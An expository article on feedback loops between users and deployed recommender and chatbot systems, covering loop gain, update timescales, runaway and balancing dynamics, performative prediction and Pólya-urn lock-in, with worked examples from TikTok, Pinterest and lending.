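# Feedback loops between users and deployed AI systems: how quickly they form and when early intervention matters

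## What the loop consists of and how its speed is measured

A feedback loop between people and a deployed AI system is a cycle in which the system's output changes what people do, and what they do changes the system's later output. Such loops can arise wherever a system adapts to its users, including in social media feeds, online shops, navigation services, decision-support software and chatbots. Repetition can enlarge a small initial tendency, cancel it or leave it unchanged. How fast the tendency changes determines how long a company, a regulator or the user has to notice and step in.

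TikTok's "For You" video feed is a simple example. A new user who picks no categories of interest gets a general feed of popular videos (TikTok, 2023). If this user lingers on three cooking videos, the app records the viewing time and shows more cooking videos, which leads the user to watch more of them. The user never has to state a preference. TikTok gives heavy weight to whether someone finishes a longer video. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *When 'For You' Isn't for You* that TikTok's feed starts from implicit signals such as watch time, whereas new users on other social networks start by choosing whom to follow.

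A cycle is one full pass round the loop, and it has five parts. The *output* is the ranked list of videos that the recommendation model produces. The *interface* presents that list on a screen, here as a stream of videos that play one after another. The *user response* is everything the person does and thinks, such as watching, swiping away, or growing curious or bored. The *recorded signal* is the part of that response that the app stores, such as seconds watched. The *update* is any change the signal makes to the next output. The cycle time is the time from an output to a later output that reflects the user's response to it.

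A person who watches a video in disgust may leave the same viewing time in the log as a person who watches it with delight. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts loops by what the system's decision feeds back into. A news recommendation that shifts a reader's opinion closes an "individual" loop, because the person has changed. A recommendation that only determines what the reader had a chance to look at closes a "feature" loop, because the record of viewing times changes even if the reader's interests don't. An "ML model" loop arises when the system's decisions determine which data the company later trains on, as when a lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan. The paper also describes a "sampling" loop, in which badly served users leave and drop out of the data, and an "outcome" loop, in which the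 decision changes what the model is predicting, as when a high interest rate makes default more likely. Someone who sees more cooking videos in a TikTok log has evidence of a feature loop, but would need to ask or test the user to learn whether there is also an individual loop.

TikTok also mixes in videos that do not match a user's expressed interests. This is called exploration, which means showing some items that the system does not predict to be best in order to gather data about them. Without it, the system would collect no evidence about the kinds of video it had stopped showing.

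### The loop as a control system

Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024), in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, describe the loop using control theory, the branch of engineering that regulates changing systems by measuring them. In a heated house, the thermostat is the controller, the room's temperature is the process under control, the heater is the actuator that carries out the controller's output, and a sensor reports the temperature back to the thermostat. In their model, DECAI (Design-Enhanced Control of AI systems), the AI system is the controller and the user is the process under control. The interface is both actuator and sensor, since the same screen shows the videos and records the user's taps.

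Before the first cycle, at time *t* = 0, the system has only the preferences that the user entered by hand, third-party information such as cookies and location, or a default setting. After that, each cycle runs through three functions:

$$O_{\text{actuated}} = f_O(O, A(d_1))$$

$$I_{\text{sensed}} = f_I(I, A(d_2))$$

$$O(t+1) = f_{\text{AI}}(O(t),\ \alpha \cdot I_{\text{sensed}}(t))$$

Here *O*(*t*) is the system's output at time *t*, for example today's recommended videos, and *I*(*t*) is the user's input, for example a like. *d*₁ and *d*₂ are design features of the interface, on the display side and the collection side respectively. *A*(*d*) is the affordance of a feature, meaning the action it invites or hinders and how strongly, on a scale from "demand" through "encourage", "request", "allow" and "discourage" to "refuse". The function *f*_O turns raw output into what the user sees, *f*_I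 turns the user's behaviour into recorded data, and *f*_AI combines the previous output with that data to produce the next output. The coefficient α sets how much the user's input counts.

TikTok's "Not Interested" option shows why the interface gets its own functions. The option sits behind a long press or a share menu, so in DECAI's terms the interface discourages users from signalling dislike. Ibrahim and colleagues hypothesise that most young users never find it. If a teenager who hasn't found the option watches a video they recognise as harmful, the only signal the system gets is viewing time, which it treats as interest.

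The update rule covers only the system's side. If α is zero, the user's behaviour has no effect on the output and there is no loop. But a large α does not guarantee a loop, because the user's input must also depend on what the interface showed. This dependence can be written as *I*(*t*) = *g*(*O*_actuated(*t*), *C*(user)), where *C*(user) is DECAI's symbol for the user's condition: cognitive ability, technical skill, expertise, context and emotional state. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the dependence in words and leave the function *g* unspecified. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024), a position paper on mathematical models of such systems, is stricter. It requires a formal interaction model to be a coupled dynamical system that captures how the AI system shapes the user's internal state, so *C*(user) must also change. The strength of the loop therefore depends on both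 sides. It is measured by the loop gain *G*, the factor by which one cycle multiplies a deviation from the starting point. The deviation grows if *G* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

A reinforcing loop enlarges deviations, while a balancing loop shrinks them, as when a user tires of cooking content, swipes past it, and so gets less of it. Engineers call these positive and negative feedback, without judging which is desirable. Ibrahim and colleagues use "optimizing" for negative feedback, by which they mean feedback that brings the system closer to its original objective. "Balancing" is safer because a loop can hold a system steady in a bad state. Reinforcing loops can also be harmless or useful. Pagan and colleagues note that control engineers often want feedback for the properties it gives a system, and they find that loops can reduce a model's biases as well as perpetuate or strengthen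 them.

The final step in DECAI, a conceptual model for producing hypotheses, is for analysts to ask how often each part of the loop updates. The interface may present output at one frequency and collect data at another, and the AI system may process that data at a third. Ibrahim and colleagues measured no speeds themselves and leave the question to people with inside access, such as developers. They also found little earlier work to draw on, since only about a quarter of the 27 articles on harmful interface design in their review mentioned long-term effects, mostly in passing.

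### Four clocks

Engineers' own papers supply many of the missing frequencies, but interpreting them requires distinguishing personalisation from retraining. Personalisation adjusts the output to one user, based on that user's recorded behaviour, without changing the model. Retraining fits the model again on newly collected data, which may include data that its earlier outputs influenced. Personalisation is enough to explain how the TikTok user's cooking habit changes that user's own feed. If the habit also changes what strangers see, because millions of viewing records have changed the model's parameters, the model has been retrained. Personalisation and retraining run at different speeds, and two further processes bring the number of timescales to four.

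The fastest feedback comes through **context within a session**. In a chat, the model computes each reply from the conversation so far, including the user's latest message, so a cycle takes seconds. *TransAct* (2023), a paper from the image-sharing platform Pinterest, describes a near equivalent for feeds, a ranking model that uses a real-time record of each user's last 100 actions whenever the user requests the home feed.

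The loop's speed also depends on how often the system updates the **stored user profile**, a longer-term summary that it computes from past behaviour and carries from visit to visit. Companies update it at very different rates. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender, built from a large language model, that rebuilds user profiles daily or hourly. *PinnerFormer* (2022), from Pinterest, reports that recomputing a profile daily instead of after every action made it 8.3 percent worse at retrieving content the user went on to engage with. The loss was 13.9 percent for a model trained only to predict the next action, which depends more on short-lived interests. *TransAct V2* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, deployed version of Pinterest's ranking model that adds a history of roughly ten thousand actions, a length based on about two years of activity. A long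 history makes the feed more stable but may also lengthen its forgetting time, the number of interactions a system needs to drop an earlier preference once the user's behaviour changes.

Pinterest's 2023 model relied more on a user's recent actions than on the user's long-term profile. When the engineers removed the record of recent actions, the model's success at ranking pins the user would save in its top three fell by 8.6 percent; when they removed the long-term profile, it fell by 2.5 percent. Using the recent actions also narrowed the range of broad topics that each user saw by 2 to 3 percent. The engineers cut that loss to about 1 percent by hiding a random stretch of the most recent day's actions from the model during training.

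**Model retraining** varies most in speed. Pinterest retrained its 2023 ranking model from scratch twice a week. OneReason trains daily on same-day interactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor retrains a coding model on users' reactions to its edits and releases a new version as often as every five hours. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) reports that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, updates different parts of one live model at different intervals. It sends out newly trained parameters for individual users and items every few minutes, and the neural network's shared parameters once a day. This blurs the line between personalisation and retraining, because some of the model's information about each user is stored in its weights.

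Companies have a commercial incentive to update their models more often. In a simulation on a week of advertising data, Liu and colleagues scored models by how reliably they ranked clicked ads above unclicked ones. The score rose from 79.66 with updates every five hours to 79.80 with updates every half hour, which is a small gain, but companies pay for gains of this kind. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies the network as the remaining bottleneck, because copying a tenth of a 200-terabyte parameter table from the training machines to the serving machines takes over 26 minutes. The paper's prototype trains on the serving machines instead and reduces the delay to less than a second.

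The loop can be slow even when training is fast. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026) notes that many production systems store finished recommendation lists and replace them only after a set interval or enough new activity. A user may therefore see yesterday's list even if the model has been updated several times since. In simulations of these delays, ranking quality on one task fell by 31 percent at 24 hours, while another task lost at most 4 percent over the range tested.

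The last clock is **change in the user's habits or beliefs**. It is the hardest to measure because server logs don't record beliefs, so researchers have to survey people, test them, or watch what they do once the system is gone. Persistent state is whatever remains after exposure ends, such as a habit, a lost skill, the accounts a person now follows, or, on the system's side, the weights of a retrained model.

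Because cycle lengths differ so much, a loop's speed means little unless it is given in both cycles and calendar time. A hypothetical loop that enlarges a tendency by 10 percent per cycle doubles it in a little over seven cycles. That takes about seven minutes in a chat with one exchange a minute, a day and a half for a model retrained every five hours, and twenty-five days for one retrained twice a week. The number of cycles describes the mechanism and allows comparison between systems, while calendar time shows how long people have to act. Calendar time matters most for critical windows, periods when an intervention can change the long-run outcome with much less effort than the same intervention would take later. One reason to expect such windows is path dependence, which means that the final outcome depends on the order of early events, including chance ones. A window that closed after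 200 videos would last one evening for a heavy user and a month for an occasional one, so "early" has to be defined in cycles or calendar time.

Calendar time alone can also hide whether a change happened over cycles of use or cycles of retraining. The extra engagement produced by Pinterest's 2023 model shrank over two weeks in which users completed many session cycles but Pinterest did not retrain the model. Outsiders are usually worse placed to tell the difference, since they can count the videos they watch but, as Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023) observe in *Human-AI Coevolution*, have no information about how often platforms retrain.

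### Half a loop and a closed loop

Much of the evidence on speed covers only how the system adapts to the user. Kaplan and colleagues sent signals from TikTok accounts they controlled and recorded how the feed changed. Other auditors use sock-puppet accounts, which are automated accounts that imitate users, to record what a platform recommends. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), the bots watched some videos for longer than others because the researchers consider watch duration the most important factor. Such tests isolate the system's adaptation, but they cannot show how users change in response, because a bot has no tastes to change. Their results also go out of date, and the same paper's subtitle refers to "Poor Reproducibility and Short-term Validity of Findings."

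An experiment that assigns people to different recommendations and then measures their choices or opinions shows the other half of the loop, the effect of recommendations on people. If the recommendations follow a fixed script, participants' behavior does not affect what they are shown next. Measuring either half alone can give a minimum cycle time, since a cycle takes at least as long as its slowest necessary step, but it cannot establish that a loop exists or whether it is reinforcing.

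Few studies observe both directions of the loop. Pedreschi and colleagues found only "a handful" that analyse the feedback mechanism, and those used real data mainly to check theoretical models. They call for studies that follow the same system over time and record, at every cycle, the recommendations users received, their reactions, and the retraining on those reactions. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) classified 144 articles in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*. They attribute part of the shortage to platforms, which own the data and rarely share it or the results of their internal experiments.

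Simulations fill some of the gap. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) used retail and music-streaming data to simulate a complete loop, with implicit feedback, periodic retraining, and users who accept a recommendation with some probability. As more simulated choices came from the recommender, individuals' consumption could grow more varied while collective demand often concentrated on popular items. Every part of the simulated loop can be observed, but the researchers assumed how users respond, so the loop's speed is partly assumed too.

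Randomised experiments on live platforms have a different weakness. They compare users who get a new system with a control group who do not, but treated users' choices also influence people in the control group, as Pappalardo and colleagues note. Once a system serves everyone, there may be no control group left. *Social Physics* (2026), a manifesto for applying physics to social systems, raises this problem for recommenders, navigation and generative assistants.

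Pinterest's engineers encountered the closed loop while testing their 2023 model. In the experiment, with 1.5 percent of home-feed visitors in each group, users who got the new model saved 11 percent more pins. When Pinterest gave the model to everyone, the improvement was larger still. The engineers attribute the difference to a positive feedback loop in which a more responsive feed led people to click and save more, those actions entered the training data, and retraining on that data raised engagement again. Such reports from inside a working system are rare, and the explanation is plausible. But the engineers did not report the size of the extra gain or how many retraining cycles it took, and they did not separate changes in users from changes in the model. A model that trains on reactions to its own recommendations might improve simply because the data suit it better, even if users' tastes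 stay the same.

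## What makes a loop amplify a tendency or damp it

In the simplest model of a feedback loop, every cycle multiplies a deviation *d* by the same loop gain *G*, so after *t* cycles it is

$$d_t = G^t \, d_0$$

At *G* = 1.05 the deviation doubles in about 14 cycles, since ln 2 / ln 1.05 ≈ 14.2. That takes about two weeks if a cycle lasts a day, and three and a half years if a cycle is a quarterly retraining. At *G* = 0.9 the deviation falls to a tenth of its size in about 22 cycles.

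The gain is the product of the responses around the loop. Suppose each extra percentage point of cooking videos in a feed raises cooking's share of the user's viewing time by 0.7 points, and each extra point of viewing time raises cooking's share of the next feed by 1.5 points. Then *G* = 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. Halving either response would lower the gain to about 0.53.

Many weak responses can add up to a gain above 1. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one chatbot that learns from *N* − 1 users while they learn from it. The chatbot gives each user's belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the chatbot's belief a weight λ₂, where a weight of 1 means as much trust as in one's own belief. The gain of a full pass is (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂, so with 100 users it exceeds 1 once both weights exceed about 0.1. The group can go wrong because users count their own views twice when the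 chatbot returns them as apparently independent confirmation. In simulations with a gain of 0.9, the group's belief converged on the truth, while at 1.1 it settled on a false value in every run. The weights are assumptions, however, and Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so a large *N* does not guarantee a large gain. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) generalises the threshold to several interacting quantities. It replaces the gain with the spectral radius of a matrix, which is roughly the factor by which the whole pattern grows per step in the long run, and compares this to the reproduction number of an epidemic.

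A loop with a gain *G* below 1 can still produce a large deviation if an outside influence keeps adding to it. If the influence adds the same amount *b* in every cycle, the deviation settles at *b*/(1 − *G*), which is ten times *b* when *G* = 0.9.

The gain can also be negative, in which case each cycle overshoots to the other side. At *G* = −0.9 the swings die out, but at −1.1 they widen, so a balancing loop can be unstable. A reinforcing loop, in turn, doesn't always grow without limit. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives saturation as one reason, since a response that flattens out can stabilise a reinforcing loop, and engineers build signal amplifiers this way. A feed can't contain more than 100 percent cooking videos, so a gain of 1.05 could only describe the early growth in their share.

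### A user whose interest runs away

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) analyses a loop that runs through the user's interests and in which nothing saturates. Its interest function μ*ₜ*(*a*) measures how much the user likes item *a* at step *t*, where an item can be a single video or a whole category. The value is large and positive for a favourite and negative for something the user dislikes. At each step the system serves a few items, the user clicks or doesn't, the system updates its predictions, and the user's interest in those items also changes.

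The paper measures how far all the user's interests together have moved from where they started, ‖μ*ₜ* − μ₀‖, and distinguishes two ways in which this distance can grow without limit:

$$\text{weak degeneracy:}\ \limsup_{t\to\infty}\|\mu_t-\mu_0\| = \infty \qquad \text{strong degeneracy:}\ \lim_{t\to\infty}\|\mu_t-\mu_0\| = \infty$$

Under weak degeneracy, the distance eventually exceeds any given bound but may later fall back below it, whereas under strong degeneracy it eventually stays above any given bound. Both definitions require the behavior they describe to occur with probability 1.

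Two theorems give sufficient conditions for degeneracy when a user sees the same item repeatedly. The first assumes there is a level of interest above which the next step always has some chance of raising interest, and below which it always has some chance of lowering it. Weak degeneracy then follows, given a technical continuity condition. The second theorem also assumes that no single step changes interest by more than a fixed amount. In addition, interest must rise on average by more than some fixed amount per step when it is very high, and fall on average by more than some fixed amount per step when it is very low. Under these conditions, interest goes to plus or minus infinity.

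Only strong degeneracy describes a runaway loop. The first theorem's conditions can be met without one. An interest that moves up and down by coin flips, with no feedback, meets them. So does an interest that is always pulled back towards normal, provided the random shocks follow a bell curve, because a large enough shock will eventually carry it past any bound.

The connection to *G* is clearest in the linear version, where μ*ₜ*₊₁ = (1 + *k*)μ*ₜ* + *b*. For *k* ≠ 0 the solution is

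$$\mu_t = \left(\mu_0 + \frac{b}{k}\right)(1+k)^t - \frac{b}{k}$$

The interest has a resting point at −*b*/*k*, and each step multiplies the distance from that point by 1 + *k*, so *G* = 1 + *k*. If *k* is between −2 and 0, the interest returns to the resting point. If *k* is positive, the distance grows exponentially, and if *k* is below −2, the interest swings ever more widely around the resting point. With *k* = 0.05 and *b* = −0.05, the resting point is 1. A user who starts at 1.1 reaches about 1.2 after 14 steps, while one who starts at 0.9 falls to about 0.8. A small initial difference determines whether the interest rises or falls, even without chance events.

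Jiang and colleagues simulated one user whose interest in each of 100 items started between −1 and 1. The system showed the user five items per step for 5,000 steps, and they averaged the results over 30 runs. The user was more likely to click on items they liked more. Clicking on an item changed the user's interest in it by δ, and not clicking when it was shown changed that interest by −δ. Each item had its own δ, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01.

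Runaway interest is built into this rule. If φ is the probability of a click, interest changes by δ(2φ − 1) per showing on average. When δ is positive and the user already likes the item, φ is above one half, so interest rises, which makes the next click more likely and raises interest further. At δ = 0.01, each showing multiplies a small interest by about 1.005 on average (the gain near indifference), so it doubles in roughly 140 showings. Later, when the user clicks almost every time, interest grows by a constant 0.01 or so per showing.

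By Jiang and colleagues' own rule, interest in an item goes to infinity only where δ is positive, although they write that it does so for every item. Where δ is negative, clicks lower interest and missed clicks raise it, which pulls interest back towards zero. About half the simulated items therefore have balancing loops. This helps to explain the narrowing, because a system that selects for clicks drops the items the user tires of and ends up with those in which interest keeps growing.

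### Why better prediction speeds up narrowing

The paper ranks five algorithms by how fast the user's interests moved away from their starting point, from fastest to slowest:

1. The *optimal oracle* has perfect information about δ and serves the five items whose interest grows fastest with clicks.
2. The *oracle* has perfect information about the user's current interests and serves the top five.
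3. *Thompson sampling* keeps a range of plausible click rates for each item, draws one at random from each range, and serves the items with the highest draws.
4. *UCB* (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to the estimated click rate of items it has seldom served, and always serves brand-new items first.
5. The *random* model picks five items blindly.

Under every algorithm except the random one, both the feed and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items. Accuracy speeds this up because an accurate system shows users what they already like, they click, and the click increases their interest. A less accurate system sometimes shows items that users don't click, and these don't start the cycle.

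Better prediction does not necessarily narrow what a whole audience watches. In the model behind *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, poor recommendations leave people with a popular default, and better ones move them to the title that suits them best. That model takes each viewer's best title as given and compares what different viewers watch, while Jiang and colleagues follow one viewer whose tastes change, so a platform could have both effects at once.

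Exploration usually slows the narrowing, but it can also speed it up. Adding a little random noise to the oracle's ranking made interests run away faster than with no noise, and they slowed down only as the noise grew. Without noise, the oracle keeps recommending the five items that happened to rank highest at the start. A little noise lets it reach items with a larger δ, which stay at the top once interest in them has grown.

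A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms suggests that something similar happens outside simulations. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For a week in 2022, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, until each user had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Night-time use rose by 14.75 percent during the campaign and was still 3.6 percent higher eight weeks after it.

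Luo and colleagues explain this as forced exploration. A system that rarely shows a user celebrity content stays in what they call an "inaction zone", where the evidence of the user's interest is too weak to trigger an update. The campaign supplied the missing evidence. Over the following eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in users' feeds was 3.9 percent higher than in the control group and the share of book videos was 2.4 percent lower. Categories that often appeared alongside celebrity content tended to gain the most. These results fit the explanation only loosely, because celebrity videos themselves gained only 0.6 percent and users also played a larger fraction of the videos they received in almost every category. The experiment shows that the campaign caused the lasting increase, but some of it may have come from a change in the users' habits.

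A growing pool of items can keep interest from running away. With a fixed pool and endless showings, at least one item must come up infinitely often, and if its δ is positive, the user's interest in it can run away. If the pool grows at least in proportion to time, the system can cap the number of times it shows any one item. In simulations of 10,000 steps, linear growth stopped the runaway under Thompson sampling, and slower growth was enough under UCB and the random model. Interest still ran away under both oracles, because they never had to try the new items. New material therefore helps only if the system shows it. It also has to differ from what already interests the user, since Jiang and colleagues treat items as unrelated. If the user is growing more interested in cooking in general, adding new cooking videos will not slow that growth.

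### A user who drifts back

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that users' interests are hidden and that studying them in practice would require a good proxy. Their theorems show what follows if interest reinforces itself, but not whether it does. A different assumption about the user gives the opposite result.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, assume that people keep some attachment to an innate opinion *x*₀. After a click on a recommendation *u*, the new opinion is a weighted average, in which *p* and *q* are the weights of the innate and the latest opinion:

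$$x_k = p\,x_0 + q\,x_{k-1} + (1-p-q)\,u_{k-1}$$

If *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.2, a person who starts firmly against a proposal (−1) but always clicks on articles in favour of it (+1) settles at an opinion of 0.25. The person has switched sides, but the shift has a limit. If the person stops clicking, the distance from their innate opinion shrinks to 40 percent of its previous size at each step. A feed that always matched the person's current opinion would have a gain of 1 − *p*, or 0.7, so it could not cause a runaway.

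The pull back to an innate opinion is also an assumption, though it has a longer record than the runaway one because it comes from the Friedkin–Johnsen model of how people in a group influence each other. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) cites extensive empirical studies supporting that model. But support for a model of social influence doesn't establish how people respond to months of a personalised feed. The result also depends heavily on *p*. At *p* = 0.01, the matching feed would have a gain of 0.99, and a deviation would take 69 steps to halve.

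### When repeated retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower may default might charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Models are usually retrained when the data shift, and the paper examines whether repeated retraining eventually settles on a stable model.

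Let θ stand for the model's parameters and *D*(θ) for the data that people generate once the bank has deployed that model. Each retraining picks the parameters that would have had the lowest average loss (a measure of error) on the data from the last deployment. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it brings about gives back the same model. Three constants determine whether the process gets there:

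- ε, the sensitivity, limits how much people respond. If the parameters change by one unit, the data shift by at most ε. The unit for this shift is the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance one has to move the data points to turn one data set into the other.
- β, the smoothness, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the minimum curvature of the loss. A high value means a steep bowl with one clear lowest point, so that a shift in the data moves the best model only a little.

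The distance to the stable model θ\* then shrinks according to

$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|$$

Retraining therefore converges on a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The fraction εβ/γ is an upper limit on the gain per retraining. If this fraction is 0.5, seven retrainings remove at least 99 percent of the initial distance from the stable model. Seven retrainings would take three and a half weeks at Pinterest's pace of two a week, and 21 months at a quarterly pace.

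The arithmetic in the paper's biased-coin example also fits the bank. Suppose that before the bank uses any model, 70 percent of one group of applicants and 30 percent of another default. The first model learns these rates, and the bank charges the first group more and the second group less. This pushes each group's default rate further from 50 percent than it originally was, by a fifth of the predicted rate's distance from 50 (ε = 0.2). The first prediction for the first group is 20 points above 50, so the group's default rate rises by 4 points to 74 percent. Retraining on the new data and deploying again raises it to 74.8 percent, then 74.96, and it settles at 75. The other group's rate settles at 25 percent, so the loop widens the gap between the groups from 40 points to 50.

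At that point the bank's model is perfectly calibrated, because it predicts a 75 percent default rate and 75 percent default. Comparing predictions with outcomes would reveal no problem, although the bank's interest rates cause five of those percentage points. Stability means only that retraining no longer changes the model. The stable model in this example does not have the lowest possible error, because a model that exaggerated the difference would make the outcomes more extreme and so easier to predict.

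If people respond too strongly to a model's predictions, retraining may never settle. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts 0.5 or more and 1 whenever it predicts less, so each retraining moves the prediction to the opposite extreme. Navigation apps face a milder version, since drivers who avoid a predicted traffic jam can prevent it. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender using data on 18,357 borrowers. To look safer, borrowers could adjust three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining converged in a few rounds when borrowers could adjust these features only a little, but did not converge when they could adjust them a lot.

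The condition is stricter than convergence requires. In the lending simulation it held only at ε = 0.01, but retraining also converged at other small values of ε. The condition is also hard to apply to large current models. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that the guarantee disappears if any one of the theorem's three assumptions fails. Neural networks generally fail the convexity assumption, so the theorem can't be used to predict whether retraining them will converge or run away.

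A loop stabilizes more easily when some of its training data has not been influenced by the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a share α of the data comes from outside the loop, the limit on the gain shrinks by a factor of 1 − α. If 30 percent of the data came from outside, a limit of 1.25 would fall to 0.875. In the retail and music simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, the rate at which users adopt recommendations plays a similar role, because it determines what share of the next round's data the recommender has influenced.

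Perdomo and colleagues reach a more reassuring result than Jiang and colleagues largely because they assume that people respond only to the current model. In their framework, a borrower's behavior doesn't depend on last year's model, so deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same data. In Jiang and colleagues' model, every past click continues to affect the user, so a system that never changed its recommendations could still shift the user's interests without limit. The two models therefore differ mainly in how much of a change persists in people after each cycle, which neither paper measures.

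### Which side adapts faster

The basic theory of performative prediction also assumes that people have finished responding before the next retraining. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption, lets both sides learn over time, and finds that the slower side leads. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers can test it and write emails that get through, so the filter's owner has in effect moved first. If the owner retrains the filter every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers in effect move first, because they have to choose emails that will still work after the filter has reacted to them. The paper calls an institution "proactive" if it updates more slowly than people do, and "reactive" if it updates faster.

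Some ride-sharing drivers have coordinated to switch off their apps together, waited for the pricing algorithm to detect a shortage and raise fares, and then logged back in. This worked because the algorithm responded quickly.

Both sides can do better if people lead. In one of the paper's examples, an institution predicts an outcome by linear regression, and people can alter their features, within a budget, to get a higher score. With a budget of 2 and true coefficients of length 1, the institution's avoidable loss is 0.40 if it leads and 0.25 if the people lead, while the people's average gain in score rises from 0.4 to 0.5. People who lead use only half their budget because they foresee that more manipulation would cause the institution to give those features less weight. This result requires a large difference in speed and people who learn to anticipate the system, so it applies better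 to spammers and organised drivers than to someone swiping through videos.

How often a company retrains relative to how fast people respond matters even if nobody plans ahead. If the company retrains when only a fraction *f* of people's response has happened, and *G* is the gain with a full response, the gain per retraining is 1 + *f*(*G* − 1). With *G* = 1.5 and *f* = 0.1, the gain per retraining is 1.05, so a deviation takes about 14 retrainings to double instead of fewer than two. The loop still grows, but people's pace now limits its speed, and retraining twice as often would mostly just halve the response in each cycle. If the loop overshoots, with *G* = −1.2, the swings widen when people respond fully, but with *f* = 0.1 the gain is 0.78 and the swings disappear. Frequent retraining can therefore stabilize a loop that overshoots, but it can't turn a reinforcing loop into a balancing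 one.

### What researchers have estimated from data

Recent work fits parts of these models to real behaviour. Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) studied the system's side in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*. They used automated sock-puppet accounts with set interests and fitted Markov models, in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. The more TikTok amplified content that matched an account's interests, the less the account engaged with hashtags that were new to it.

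On the user's side, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) models viewing choices on Netflix and separates what a user would like anyway, which may change over time, from the added effect of seeing a title recommended. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses a simpler quantity, the share of people in a sample who changed their behaviour because of a prediction, such as drivers who took another route. It illustrates its results with data from the German public employment service, where a balancing loop can form because someone predicted to be unemployed for a long time can get a training place that shortens their unemployment.

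*Causal Estimation of Share-Induced Engagement with Flywheel Effects* (2026) comes closest to estimating a gain directly. It models how many further views one view causes through sharing. If each view caused another half a view, one initial view would lead to two views in total, by the same formula 1/(1 − *G*) as before. However, this loop runs from person to person and would exist even if the platform's algorithm never adapted.

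None of these estimates gives *G* for a loop in which both the people and the system change. The Chinese sleep-reminder experiment allows a rough calculation if the difference between its two groups is treated as the deviation, because the researchers tracked it for eight weeks after the campaign. The difference in night-time use fell from 13.8 percent to 3.6 percent, an average weekly gain of about 0.85. But a constant gain fits the data poorly, because at least two thirds of the decline came in the first week, when the platform stopped boosting the videos, and the rest was much slower.

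## Why early chance events can decide the outcome

The loop gain describes what happens to a deviation once it exists. In a newly launched system, the deviation itself often comes from luck. If the first few people to open a music app happen to download the same song, a list sorted by downloads puts that song at the top, and thousands of later listeners see it first. Whether those early downloads determine what later listeners hear depends on how strongly each choice raises the chance of another like it, and on how much evidence the system had at the start.

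### Pólya's urn

The standard model of this process is an urn that the mathematician George Pólya used to describe processes such as the spread of infectious disease. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) describes a version that starts with one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. A second red raises it to 3/4, while a black brings it back to 1/2. In a feed, each ball could stand for a click and each colour for a topic, with the system choosing topics in proportion to past clicks.

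The share of red balls settles as the urn fills, because one more ball among a thousand hardly changes it, but the value it settles at is random. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely, so one urn might end up 12 percent red and an identical one 81 percent red. Economists call this lock-in. On average, each draw leaves the share unchanged, so an early lead persists without growing, which corresponds to a loop gain of exactly 1.

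How early the outcome settles follows from the variance of the final share. If the urn starts with *a* red and *b* black balls, the final share follows what statisticians call a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, whose variance is

$$\frac{ab}{(a+b)^2(a+b+1)}$$

After *n* draws the urn holds *a* + *b* + *n* balls, and from then on it behaves like a new urn with those contents. The same formula therefore gives the variance that still lies ahead. Averaging this over everything that could have happened in the first *n* draws, and dividing by the original variance, gives the expected fraction that is still undecided:

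$$\frac{a+b}{a+b+n}$$

When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the first draw settles a third of the variance in the final colour split, and only 20 percent remains unsettled after 8 draws. When it starts with ten of each, half remains unsettled after 20 draws.

| Draws | Undecided, starting from 1 + 1 | Undecided, starting from 10 + 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 71% |
| 20 | 9% | 50% |
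| 80 | 2% | 20% |

Measuring by variance makes the outcome look more settled than it is. When 20 percent of the variance remains in the smaller urn, the final share will still typically differ from the current one by about 13 percentage points.

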